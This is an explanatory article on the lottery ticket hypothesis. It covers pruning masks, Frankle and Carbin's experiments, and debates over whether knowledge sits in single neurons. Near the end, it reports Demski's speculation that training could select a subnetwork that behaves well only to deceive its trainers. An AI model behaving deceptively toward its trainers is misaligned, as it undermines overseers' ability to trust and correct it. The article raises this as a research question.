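# The lottery ticket hypothesis and where knowledge sits in a neural network

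## Weights, neurons and the question of where knowledge sits

The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large neural network with random starting values contains a much smaller network that could train alone, from those same values, and match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed it in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* after experiments on small image classifiers, and called the smaller network a winning ticket. The finding also seems to bear on where a trained network stores what it has learned, and whether anyone can find it by studying neurons one at a time. Whether it does depends a good deal on what one means by a weight, a neuron and "where".

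### Layers, weights and training

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel and the last holds one score per category. A neuron, or unit, is one element of a layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, usually along with a constant, and puts the total through a fixed function. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. With inputs 2, 1, 0 and 3 and weights 0.5, −1, 2 and 1, the total is 1 − 1 + 0 + 3 = 3, so a ReLU neuron's output, or activity, is 3. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each filter counts as one neuron. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture.

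Weights far outnumber neurons. One of Frankle and Carbin's networks, Lenet-300-100, sorts images of handwritten digits. It has 410 neurons, in layers of 300, 100 and 10, and about 266,000 weights.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. A program runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. It works out how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. This is gradient descent, and the version that uses a fresh random batch at each step is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Lenet's training took 50,000 steps of 60 images each and used Adam, a variant of this method. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activities change with every input,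 so whatever the network has learned must persist in the weights, even though it is visible only in the activities.

### Pruning and masks

Pruning means deleting weights from a network. The simplest rule is to delete the weights closest to zero after training, on the reasoning that they add little to any neuron's total. Frankle and Carbin note that pruning can remove more than 90% of a network's weights without harming its accuracy.

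A mask records the choice as a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, with a one for every weight that stays. If θ is the list of all weights, m the mask and f(x; θ) the network's output on input x, the pruned network computes f(x; m ⊙ θ), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. What remains is a subnetwork. Its density is the share of weights that stay, so a density of 20% is a sparsity of 80%. (Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" for the share that stays, which can trip up a reader of their graphs.)

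Some pruning methods delete whole neurons, but Frankle and Carbin's deletes individual weights, so the subnetwork it leaves can still include every neuron. For example, a layer of 4 neurons with 4 inputs each has 16 weights, of which pruning might keep 4. Each group of digits below represents one neuron's four incoming weights.

| Neuron | Spread mask | Concentrated mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
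| 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |

Both masks have a density of 25%. The spread mask leaves all four neurons working, each with a single input. The concentrated mask leaves neuron 1 unchanged, but the other three no longer respond to any input.

If four neurons have four weights each, there are 1,820 ways to keep 4 of the 16 weights. Only 4 of these put every surviving weight on one neuron, while 256 put one weight on each, and 1,408 (77%) leave at least three neurons connected. A random mask therefore tends to spread across neurons. In Lenet, a density of 20% leaves about 53,000 weights, or about 130 per neuron if they fall evenly. Real masks are not random and could concentrate on a few neurons, so one has to measure how far a particular ticket spreads.

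A neuron that remains after pruning may also respond differently to its inputs. If the neuron with weights 0.5, −1, 2 and 1 keeps only the first weight, its output on the same inputs drops from 3 to 1, and it will be active on some other inputs where it used to be inactive.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) shows that this difference matters mathematically by comparing two ways to prune a random, untrained network into a useful one. Removing whole neurons from a shallow network is equivalent to learning with random features, in which each remaining neuron computes what it computed at the start and learning can only adjust how the outputs combine. Removing individual weights is strictly more powerful because it can change the neurons themselves. Under the mild assumption that the data are bounded, it can efficiently approximate ReLU neurons. A result about subsets of weights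 therefore does not automatically apply to subsets of neurons.

### Three meanings of "where knowledge sits"

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) survey methods for interpreting the insides of neural networks, and treat weights, neurons, subnetworks and internal representations as separate objects of study. People often switch between these when they discuss where knowledge sits, and the phrase can mean at least three different things.

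One question is which weights are enough to *learn* a task. In lottery ticket experiments, researchers test this by deleting the other weights, resetting the remaining ones to their starting values and training them. The results show whether those weights can be trained to do the task. A weight can belong to a winning ticket before the network has processed any examples.

Another question is which weights a trained network needs to *perform* the task. The usual test is ablation, which means switching off part of the trained network, without retraining, and seeing what abilities it loses. These weights may differ from the ones needed to learn the task. Training a ticket alone produces a different network from training the whole, and the whole network may have come to rely on weights outside the ticket.

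The remaining meaning concerns the activity that represents a given feature, rather than the weights. A feature is some property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture or of French in a text. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied this in language models with probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a feature from neurons' activity. They limited each probe to k neurons and varied k. If a probe does well with k = 1, a single neuron carries the feature, whereas if only a large k works, the information is spread across many neurons. A successful probe shows that the feature can be read from those neurons, but not that the network uses it.

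A model can depend on a neuron even when researchers find no relevant feature in it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons by the effect of switching them off. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer (the gap between the scores of the two options) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activities with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved. The activities were nearly the same on every question, so they could hardly have encoded a particular answer, such as Paris. The model depended on a steady signal from those neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried anything specific to the question.

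### Local codes, distributed codes and superposition

In a local representation, each feature has its own neuron. One neuron might represent cats, another chairs and a third bread. Neuroscientists speak of "grandmother cells", after a hypothetical brain cell that fires only when a person sees their grandmother. Researchers have looked in artificial networks for similar neurons, often called concept units, whose activity corresponds to a concept that people can name.

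In a distributed representation, a feature is a pattern over several neurons. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with the same three concepts, in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Neuron 1 responds to both cats and chairs, so it might seem muddled if recorded alone, but the code as a whole is orderly. If each concept adds its strength to both of its neurons, the strength of "cat" is half of (activity 1 + activity 2 − activity 3), and similar sums recover the other two, for any mixture of the three.

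In *Using Single-Neuron Representations for Hierarchical Concepts as Abstractions of Multi-Neuron Representations*, Lynch (2024) points out that one reason models of the brain use several neurons per concept is to tolerate the failure of a limited number of neurons. Lynch adds that models with one neuron per concept are easier to analyse but less realistic.

Superposition is a special case in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping patterns of activity. For example, two neurons can hold three features if dog is (1, 0), car is (0, 1) and tree is (1, 1). A dog and a car together then produce the same activity as a tree, and no formula can tell the two cases apart, so the scheme works only if dogs and cars seldom appear together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with five concepts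 in two neurons, which has the same problem.

Networks are pushed towards such codes when they have more independent concepts to represent than neurons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) observes that such a network cannot give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. The paper uses "superposition" for any case in which one neuron encodes several concepts, which is more usually called polysemanticity. The two terms are worth distinguishing because neurons can encode several concepts even when there is no shortage of neurons. In the cat, chair and bread code, every neuron has two meanings, although there are as many neurons as concepts.

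### From tickets to neurons: a four-step argument

With these terms in hand, one can set out the inference from lottery tickets to the study of neurons:

1. A small subset of a network's weights can learn what the whole network learns.
2. That subset lies across many or all of the neurons.
3. Many other subsets can do the same.
4. So knowledge sits in arbitrary groups of neurons, and reading neurons singly misleads.

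Frankle and Carbin do not argue this. They hope to use tickets to speed up training, design better networks and improve the theory of learning, but they do not list interpreting neurons as a goal. They do add a conjecture, which they say is untested, that SGD "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". According to *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an essay on the GreaterWrong site, people often call this conjecture the lottery ticket hypothesis. The mix-up matters here because the hypothesis by itself implies nothing about where a large network stores its knowledge. If training the network mostly amounts to training a ticket inside it, as the conjecture suggests, then step 1 reveals something about where that knowledge sits.

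Other authors supply parts of the argument. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) gives a version of step 1 when it describes the core intuition that "only a small subset of weights is critical for performance". This wording shifts the claim from learning a task to performing it. Grosse and Backes (2020) support step 3 in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*. They got a different ticket from each training run and concluded that a network holds a distribution of capable subnetworks rather than a single winning ticket. The LessWrong post *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* goes further and describes a large network as an ensemble of candidate circuits that training explores in parallel.

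Some of these alternatives may be near copies of one another. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023), which trains small networks to compute x², a "ticket" is a matched pair of neurons whose incoming weights differ only in sign. A network of 50 such neurons divides into 25 pairs, but the paper counts only about 3 independent tickets among them. (These tickets are also small sets of neurons, so step 2 fails for them outright.)

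Other papers defend this conclusion without mentioning lottery tickets. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) objects to examining neurons in isolation because doing so assumes a one-to-one match between neurons and properties, which is "in no way guaranteed to hold". *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) says that focusing on individual neurons is insufficient because of polysemanticity. Both papers start from what neurons respond to, which is at least the right kind of evidence for a claim about representation.

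*Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (2022) comes closest to connecting tickets with neurons. It identifies groups of neurons that are jointly informative about the right answer, resets them to their initial weights and retrains them with the other neurons frozen. Accuracy fell least with these groups, while neurons picked for their individual informativeness did about as well as neurons picked at random. This gives some support for studying groups of neurons, but not arbitrary groups, since the method depends on choosing them carefully. None of these works covers all of steps 1 to 4.

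The conclusion is in dispute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features that researchers extract with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks built to untangle superposition. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire went much further. He argues, in passages quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, that most neurons that seem to respond to a jumble of things respond to one concept and its offshoots, such as a neuron for "iy" that grows to cover "diy" and then "do it yourself". *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that understanding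 some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture.

Step 4 does not follow from steps 1 to 3, even if all three are true. In the layer of 4 neurons, a task might require only that four positive inputs reach the next layer separately. The spread mask is enough for this task, though it keeps only a quarter of the weights, with one on each neuron. The same is true of all 24 masks that pair each input with its own neuron, so the first three steps hold. Yet the representation under every one of these masks is perfectly local, because each neuron carries only one input. The concentrated mask, which keeps all its weights on a single neuron, mixes the inputs together.

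"Arbitrary" could mean two things here. It may be arbitrary which neuron ends up with a given role, as it is across the 24 masks, or each neuron's role may be an arbitrary mixture. Only the mixture would make it misleading to read neurons individually. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, report the first, milder kind in their toy networks, where a retrained ticket often expresses the same family of feature codes on a different row of the weight matrix, in effect on a different neuron. Using tickets to show that neurons have mixed roles would require examining both the weights in a network's ticket and what the neurons in that same network respond to.

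## Frankle and Carbin's retraining experiment

Researchers have pruned trained networks since at least 1990, and pruned networks work well as long as they keep their trained weights. But when researchers gave a pruned network new random weights and trained it from scratch, it was usually less accurate than the original. This was puzzling because pruning had shown that so few weights were enough. Frankle and Carbin looked for an explanation in the starting weights. Their experiment adds one step to ordinary pruning, which is to reset the remaining weights to the exact values they had before training.

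### The hypothesis in symbols

Let θ₀ be the network's random starting weights. As the full network trains from θ₀, its loss on a validation set (images held back from training) falls, reaches a minimum and then rises again, because the network starts to fit quirks of the training images. Say the minimum comes at step j, and the network's accuracy at that step, on a separate set of test images, is a. Now choose a mask m and train the subnetwork from m ⊙ θ₀ on the same training images, holding the mask fixed. Call its step and accuracy j′ and a′. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that some mask exists for which

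j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ| is the number of weights in the full network. Without the last condition the claim would be trivial, since a mask of all ones meets the other two. The paper sets no threshold for "far fewer", but most of its tickets have 10–20% of the original weights or less.

The hypothesis requires only that at least one such mask exists, which makes it hard to refute. When a search finds no ticket, as happened with the deeper networks VGG-19 and Resnet-18 at their usual learning rates, a suitable mask may still exist.

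### Iterative magnitude pruning

The search method has five steps:

1. Draw random starting weights θ₀ and store a copy.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. In each layer, delete a set share of the remaining weights, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their stored values in θ₀.
5. Go back to step 2, and continue until the network is small enough.

Take a layer with just four weights, and suppose one round deletes half of them.

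| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| After training | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.6 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ticket's start | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Frankle and Carbin use the trained weights to find the mask, then apply it to the network's initial weights. A ticket's weights therefore still have their original random values, but the choice of which weights to keep already reflects the training images. Frankle and Carbin acknowledge this and suggest that the mask builds in a bias suited to the task, since they use the training data so heavily to find it.

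Pruning in a single step ("one-shot" pruning) also finds tickets. On Lenet, one-shot tickets learned faster than the full network when between 67.5% and 17.6% of the weights remained. Pruning over repeated rounds found tickets that were smaller, faster to learn and more accurate, so the paper mostly uses those. Deleting 10% or 20% of the weights in each round kept the network accurate at smaller sizes than deleting 40% or more. Frankle and Carbin also tried resetting the weights to θ₀ only at the end, but resetting them after every round gave better results on all the smaller networks.

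### Lenet, round by round

Lenet's first hidden layer has 784 × 300 = 235,200 weights, one for each pairing of a pixel with a neuron. The second has 300 × 100 = 30,000 and the output layer 100 × 10 = 1,000, which makes 266,200 in all. Each round removes 20% of the remaining weights in the two hidden layers. The output layer is so small that pruning it soon does harm, so it loses only 10%. After n rounds the number of weights left is

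265,200 × 0.8ⁿ + 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ

Every round is a complete training run. Frankle and Carbin checked the validation loss every 100 steps and afterwards found the step where it was lowest. They call this point early stopping, because someone watching the loss would stop training there, and use it to measure how fast a network learns. The results below are averages over five separate networks.

| Rounds | Weights left | Density | Compared with the full network |
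| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 136,500 | 51.3% | Learns faster, higher accuracy |
| 7 | 56,100 | 21.1% | Early stopping comes 38% sooner |
| 9 | 36,000 | 13.5% | Accuracy peaks, over 0.3 points higher |
| 15 | 9,540 | 3.6% | Speed and accuracy about equal |
| 16 | 7,650 | 2.9% | Accuracy lower |

The gains are small in absolute terms. On the 10,000 test images, 0.3 percentage points is about 30 more digits read correctly. But any gain is striking with 86% of the weights gone. By the end of training, nearly all the networks, pruned or not, classified every training image correctly, yet the tickets were up to 0.35 points better on the test images. They seem to generalize better as well as learn faster.

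Pruning a network to 3.6% of its weights takes fifteen full training runs before the ticket itself can be trained, so the method uses more computation than it saves. It is useful instead as evidence that such subnetworks exist.

### Small convolutional networks

Frankle and Carbin then tested three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The networks were called Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 after their number of convolutional layers. The pattern was the same, but the gains were about ten times larger.

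| Network | Weights | Fastest learning | Largest accuracy gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times as fast, at 8.8% density | 3.4 points, at 4.6% |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times as fast, at 9.2% | 3.5 points, at 11.1% |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times as fast, at 15.1% | 3.3 points, at 26.4% |

All three networks stayed above their original accuracy at every density over 2%. Frankle and Carbin's runs with dropout give some evidence on whether pruning merely made up for a defect in training, such as overfitting. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, switches off a random half of the neurons at each training step. It raised Conv-6's accuracy by 2.4 points, and pruning then added up to 4.7 more, so pruning does at least something that dropout does not.

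The effect of pruning also depended on which layers were pruned. In all three networks, pruning only the convolutional layers improved both accuracy and speed, while pruning only the fully connected layers at the end generally made both worse. The headline figures are for the whole network, so they don't show this difference.

### What makes a ticket win

A ticket consists of a mask and a set of starting weights, and either might explain its success. To separate their effects, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask and drew new random starting weights from the original distribution, three times per ticket. If the mask alone were responsible, the redrawn networks should have done just as well.

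The redrawn networks did much worse than the tickets. On Lenet, they learned more slowly with every round of pruning, and their accuracy fell below the full network's after seven rounds, when 21.1% of the weights remained. The tickets' accuracy didn't fall below the full network's until sixteen rounds, when 2.9% remained. At 21%, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as a network with the same mask and new weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate.

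On Lenet, redrawn tickets beat networks with random masks of the same size, so the mask still matters there. Frankle and Carbin guessed that it selects the useful pixels, since the digits sit in the middle of the picture and the edges are mostly blank. On the convolutional networks, they found no significant difference between a redrawn ticket and a random mask. They also suggested that the ticket's structure explains why Conv-2 and Conv-4 held their accuracy or even improved under moderate pruning with redrawn weights. But if random masks do equally well, the benefit more likely comes from having fewer weights.

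The convolutional masks also matter. In his 2023 MIT thesis, Frankle reports the opposite control, which leaves the starting weights unchanged but shuffles which ones get pruned within each layer. Accuracy drops then too, so the advantage depends on having particular values in particular places.

Frankle and Carbin tested whether a ticket wins just because its starting weights are the right size. In Lenet's second hidden layer and output layer, weights that started near zero tended to end near zero and get pruned, so the ticket's starting values cluster on either side of zero with a gap between. For the test, they drew new starting weights for each layer from the ticket's own starting values in that layer. In the four-weight example, this might put −0.4 where 0.1 used to be. The resampled networks did little better than those with ordinary random weights, so the size of the starting weights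 doesn't explain why the ticket wins.

Pruning the smallest weights before any training, on the theory that they never mattered, did even worse than keeping the ticket's mask and redrawing its weights. In the four-weight example, this would delete weight 1, which training makes the largest of all. Something similar happens in Lenet's first hidden layer, which has 88% of the weights. Under Adam, the weights that remained there after pruning had the same distribution of starting values as the whole layer, so a weight's initial size was a poor guide to whether it would end up in the ticket.

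The starting values need not be exact. Frankle and Carbin added random noise to them, measured against the spread σ of each layer's original starting weights. Noise of 0.5σ barely changed the accuracy, and even with noise of 3σ the tickets beat the redrawn networks. This is surprising, because noise that strong should leave only about 60% of normally distributed weights with their original sign, when pure chance would leave 50%. (The comparison is not perfectly clean. Adding so much noise also makes the weights about three times as large, which redrawing them does not.)

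### Were the winning weights already trained?

Frankle and Carbin tested whether a ticket's weights start near their final values, in which case one could say that the knowledge was there from the beginning. They measured how far each weight moved while the full Lenet trained, and found that the weights that ended up in the ticket moved further than the others, usually away from zero. They conclude that the ticket was not already trained, and that its starting point may instead lie in a region where the training method works especially well.

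The evidence is weaker than it looks, as the paper points out. Magnitude pruning keeps the weights that end up large, and a weight can become large by moving a long way. In the four-weight example, the kept weights moved by 0.8 and 0.2, and the pruned weights moved by 0.1 and 0.15. The selection rule alone could produce this pattern, even in a network where tickets had no special role. The result still counts against the idea that a ticket's weights start close to their trained values, but it can't show that they moved more in the full network because they formed a ticket.

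How close a ticket starts to its final state may also depend on whether one measures individual weights or features. Bebchuk and Shavit compared features and found that tickets in their toy networks start near the codes they end up with. Weights could change a lot while the feature they jointly form changes rather little.

*Iterative Magnitude Pruning Reduces Weight-Space Coupling* offers another possible reason why tickets train well. It measures how much the effects of changing different weights overlap. When they overlap a lot, adjusting each weight separately is an inefficient way to improve the network. Pruning reduced the overlap in several image networks, apparently by more than their smaller size could explain. It also brought Adam's steps closer to those of the natural gradient, a method that corrects for the overlap but takes more computation. Pruning did not do this for plain SGD,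 which weakens better steps as a general explanation for winning tickets, because SGD benefits from the tickets at least as much as Adam does. Frankle and Carbin's Lenet tickets matched the full network at densities under 1% with SGD, compared with about 3.6% with Adam.

### The conjecture about gradient descent

Everything so far concerns subnetworks trained alone. Frankle and Carbin also conjecture, but do not test, that when SGD trains the full network, it finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork inside it. This would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, since a network with more weights contains more possible subnetworks and is therefore more likely to contain a well-initialized one.

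Their experiment could hardly have tested it, because a ticket trained alone need not end up with the same weights as it would inside the full network, as a commenter on the LessWrong forum notes.

Frankle and Carbin do have some indirect evidence, from versions of Lenet with larger and smaller hidden layers. With the same number of weights remaining, tickets from larger networks were more accurate, as the conjecture predicts. But they learned only marginally faster. And whatever the size of the network it came from, a ticket fell back to the full network's accuracy at somewhere between 9,000 and 15,000 weights. There is a competing explanation for the better accuracy as well, which is that a larger network still has more neurons after pruning and so can arrange the same number of connections in more ways. (The connections do spread out. Each neuron in Lenet keeps roughly its proportional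 share of incoming weights.)

A better case for the conjecture comes from a problem simple enough for proofs. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), Edelman, Goel and colleagues studied networks that learn sparse parities. A sparse parity is like a light bulb with n switches, of which only k are connected, and flipping any connected switch turns the bulb on or off. The network has to work out which switches are connected from examples of switch settings and the bulb's state. Finding only some of them doesn't help, because any set of fewer than k switches is uncorrelated with the bulb. With 50 switches and 3 connected, there are 19,600 possible sets of connected switches.

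Neurons in the hidden layer start with different random weights, and some need fewer examples than others to learn the signal. Edelman and colleagues show that the luckiest neurons determine how many examples the whole network needs, so a wider network can learn from fewer examples. In one version of their theorem, each neuron starts with s incoming connections, where s is less than k. The number of neurons required then grows as (n/k)ˢ, and the number of examples as (n/k)ᵏ⁻ˢ⁻¹. For n = 50 switches with k = 5 connected, and ignoring constant factors, s = 1 requires 10 neurons and 1,000 examples, while s = 3 requires 1,000 neurons and 10 examples. Their experiments showed the same trade-off between width and data.

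This closely matches the conjecture, at least for two-layer networks on one artificial task. Unlike the conjecture's tickets, though, the tickets here are single neurons with lucky weights, and the result gives no reason to think that what the network learns must be scattered over arbitrary groups of neurons.

Results from other small models suggest that training may use many tickets at once. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* found that the squared error of networks learning x² fell in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of weights, rather than 1/N⁴ as existing theory predicted. The paper proposes that a wider network contains more tickets and averages them, just as averaging ten independent measurements cuts the squared error to a tenth. Its authors have since added a note calling their theory questionable, although they stand by the measurements. *Explaining Machine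 Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) points to several studies in which some hidden neurons learn the structure of the data while the rest play a smaller part, but leaves the link with lottery tickets to be tested.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that subnetworks extracted from larger networks could match the full network's accuracy only when retrained from a point early in training, so luck in the initial weights can't fully explain these subnetworks' success.

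### How later readers have used it

People on AI alignment forums took up the conjecture, often in a stronger form. In *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether the conjecture gave a reason to expect networks to keep improving as they grow, since a larger network holds more tickets. Abram Demski replied that this depends on how ticket quality is distributed. If outstanding tickets exist but are rare, adding more tickets keeps improving the network, but if quality levels off quickly, extra tickets add little.

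In Kokotajlo's summary of the hypothesis, a random network contains a subnetwork "already decent at the task", and training reinforces it while dampening the others. This is a much stronger claim than that the network contains a subnetwork that *trains* well. According to *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kokotajlo and another reader, Daniel Filan, seem to have agreed that the original experiments do not imply the stronger claim.

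The same essay describes other uses of the hypothesis. Evan Hubinger speculated that tickets might explain double descent, in which test error falls as networks grow, rises around the size at which they can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. He guessed that training has to use the whole network around that size, while a larger network has room to rely on its winning tickets alone. Demski worried that if training selects from subnetworks that already exist, one that behaves well only to deceive its trainers could be there from the start, and would be as likely to be selected as an honest one with the same score. This worry depends on the stronger version of the hypothesis, because a subnetwork that is merely easy to train has no aims at the start.

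Milder forms of the selection idea are still in use. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) says that practical training "resembles identification of a pre-existing subnetwork", but only in settings where researchers have found tickets, and it does not claim this as a theorem.

Wentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, rejects the strong version. He doubts that any random network contains a neuron that reliably responds to dogs, which he thinks training would need if it only picked out an existing ability. A mask might turn part of a random network into a dog detector, but in his view the masking then creates much of that ability, because it changes what the remaining neurons compute. He imagines a network in which every pair of neurons has many connections, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Keeping only the 1 and the 4 gives a combined weight of 5, and other choices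 can give any whole number. A mask can therefore produce any circuit with that number of neurons, yet it would be odd to say that the unmasked network contains anything useful.

This is a good objection to Kokotajlo's version, but it is less damaging to Frankle and Carbin's own conjecture, which requires only a subnetwork that is easy to train. Commenters also questioned why a single neuron should be the standard, since training could easily use a detector spread over a weighted sum of several neurons.

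Wentworth's alternative does away with subnetworks. If the weights of a very large network change only slightly in training, by an amount Δθ, then its output is close to

f(x; θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ

with the derivatives taken at the starting weights. Each choice of Δθ gives a different function, and these functions are the new "tickets". Training rules out the ones that don't fit the data and in effect picks one of the rest at random.

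As Wentworth concedes in the comments, the function each neuron computes doesn't change during training in this model, so the approximation can't explain how networks learn features. Edelman and colleagues cite a proof that, to learn parity, models of this kind need a number of examples that grows as nᵏ, however large the network. Networks whose neurons do change can learn it with far fewer.

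## Larger networks and rewinding to early training

Lenet and the earlier convolutional networks were small even by 2018 standards, so Frankle and Carbin also tested two deeper networks of a kind used in practice. They trained VGG-19, which has about 20 million weights, and Resnet-18, which has about 270,000, to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. Frankle and colleagues later pointed out that "Resnet-18" was a mistake, since the network has 20 layers and is properly called ResNet-20. To prune these two networks, Frankle and Carbin compared weights across all the convolutional layers at once instead of removing the same fraction from each. VGG-19's first layer has 1,728 weights and its last convolutional layer has 2.35 million, so the small layers would run short of weights first if every layer lost the same fraction.

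Whether the search found tickets depended on the learning rate, the step size η in gradient descent. Both networks normally start at a rate of 0.1, and the schedule divides it by 10 at two later points.

| Network | Starting rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 0.1 | No tickets; no better than redrawn weights |
| VGG-19 | 0.01 | Within 1 point of the full network down to 3.5% density |
| VGG-19 | 0.1 with warmup | Tickets down to 1.5% density |
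| Resnet-18 | 0.1, with or without warmup | No tickets |
| Resnet-18 | 0.01 | Tickets, at best 89.5% accurate |
| Resnet-18 | 0.03 with warmup | Tickets down to 11.8% density, at best 90.5% accurate |

During warmup, the learning rate rises steadily from zero to its full value. This took 10,000 of about 112,000 training steps for VGG-19 and 20,000 of 30,000 for Resnet-18, and Resnet-18's rate reached its peak just as it was scheduled to fall.

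The low learning rate also limits accuracy. Resnet-18's best tickets at 0.01 match the full network trained at that rate, but the full network trained at the usual rate of 0.1 reaches 90.5%, a point higher. Warmup closed that gap, but Frankle and Carbin could not explain why it was needed.

### Pruned networks with fresh weights

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, questioned whether the starting weights matter. They pruned trained networks, gave the smaller networks that remained new random weights and trained them again. Some runs used the same number of epochs (passes through the training images) as the full network, and others used more because each epoch takes less computation in a smaller network. They compared the results with fine-tuning, the usual practice, in which the pruned network keeps its trained weights and trains a little longer.

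Most of Liu and colleagues' experiments removed whole filters, and so whole neurons. In nearly all of these, training the pruned network from fresh weights worked at least as well as fine-tuning it. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories, a pruned ResNet-34 reached 72.6% accuracy after fine-tuning and 73.0% from fresh weights with the longer training. They also ran the lottery ticket comparison on networks pruned this way, and the original starting weights gave no advantage over new ones at either a high or a low learning rate.

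This result is more direct evidence about neurons than the ticket experiments are. Keeping the chosen neurons and their starting weights didn't help, though it should have if the network owed its success to particular neurons with lucky starting weights. But the comparison chose filters only by the total size of their trained weights, so it can't rule out lucky neurons that this rule would miss.

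Removing individual weights gave a more mixed picture.

| Network and images | Weights removed | Fine-tuned | Fresh weights, same epochs | Fresh weights, longer training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 74.9% |

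On the small photographs, fresh weights were usually enough until pruning became severe, but on ImageNet they mostly fell short even with 40% of the weights left.

Liu and colleagues then compared tickets with redrawn networks, whose weights had been drawn afresh, at two learning rates. With 80% of the weights removed from a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the ticket reached 90.9% accuracy at a rate of 0.01, and the redrawn network reached 89.7%. At 0.1 they were about equal, at 91.8% and 91.7%. The redrawn network was more accurate at the high rate than the ticket was at the low one. They concluded that the learning rate explained why their results on CIFAR-10 seemed to contradict Frankle and Carbin's.

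Frankle and Carbin replied that both findings could be true at different densities. They agreed that VGG-19 can lose 80% of its weights and still train well from a new random initialization, and suggested that a network with so many excess weights doesn't need a lucky one. With learning-rate warmup, though, they found winning tickets keeping only 1.5% of the weights, and at that density, networks with new random weights did much worse.

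Later measurements support the reply but add a condition. The original starting weights matter when the network is very sparse and the training schedule is also gentle enough. Frankle and colleagues pruned the similar VGG-16 to 1.5% of its weights. With warmup, the ticket reached 93.2% accuracy and the redrawn network 90.7%. Without warmup, the figures were 90.9% and 91.0%, so the original starting weights gave no advantage at the usual learning rate, even at this very low density.

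### A harder test on ImageNet and translation

In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tested the lottery ticket hypothesis on larger tasks, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Transformer, the design behind modern language models, on English-to-German translation. For each model, they took masks at densities from 50% down to 2% and retrained the masked network from either its original starting weights or new ones. They tested five masks per density for the Transformer and three for ResNet-50, and trained several copies with each mask.

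None of the retrained networks matched the ones that had been pruned during training, and the gap widened as the density fell. Doubling the training time helped the networks with new weights but didn't close the gap. Pruning itself can preserve accuracy. With a longer schedule, Gale and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 to a density of 20% and kept 76.5% accuracy, against 76.7% for the full network. A sparse network could therefore do the task almost as well as the full one, but training it from the beginning didn't reach the same accuracy.

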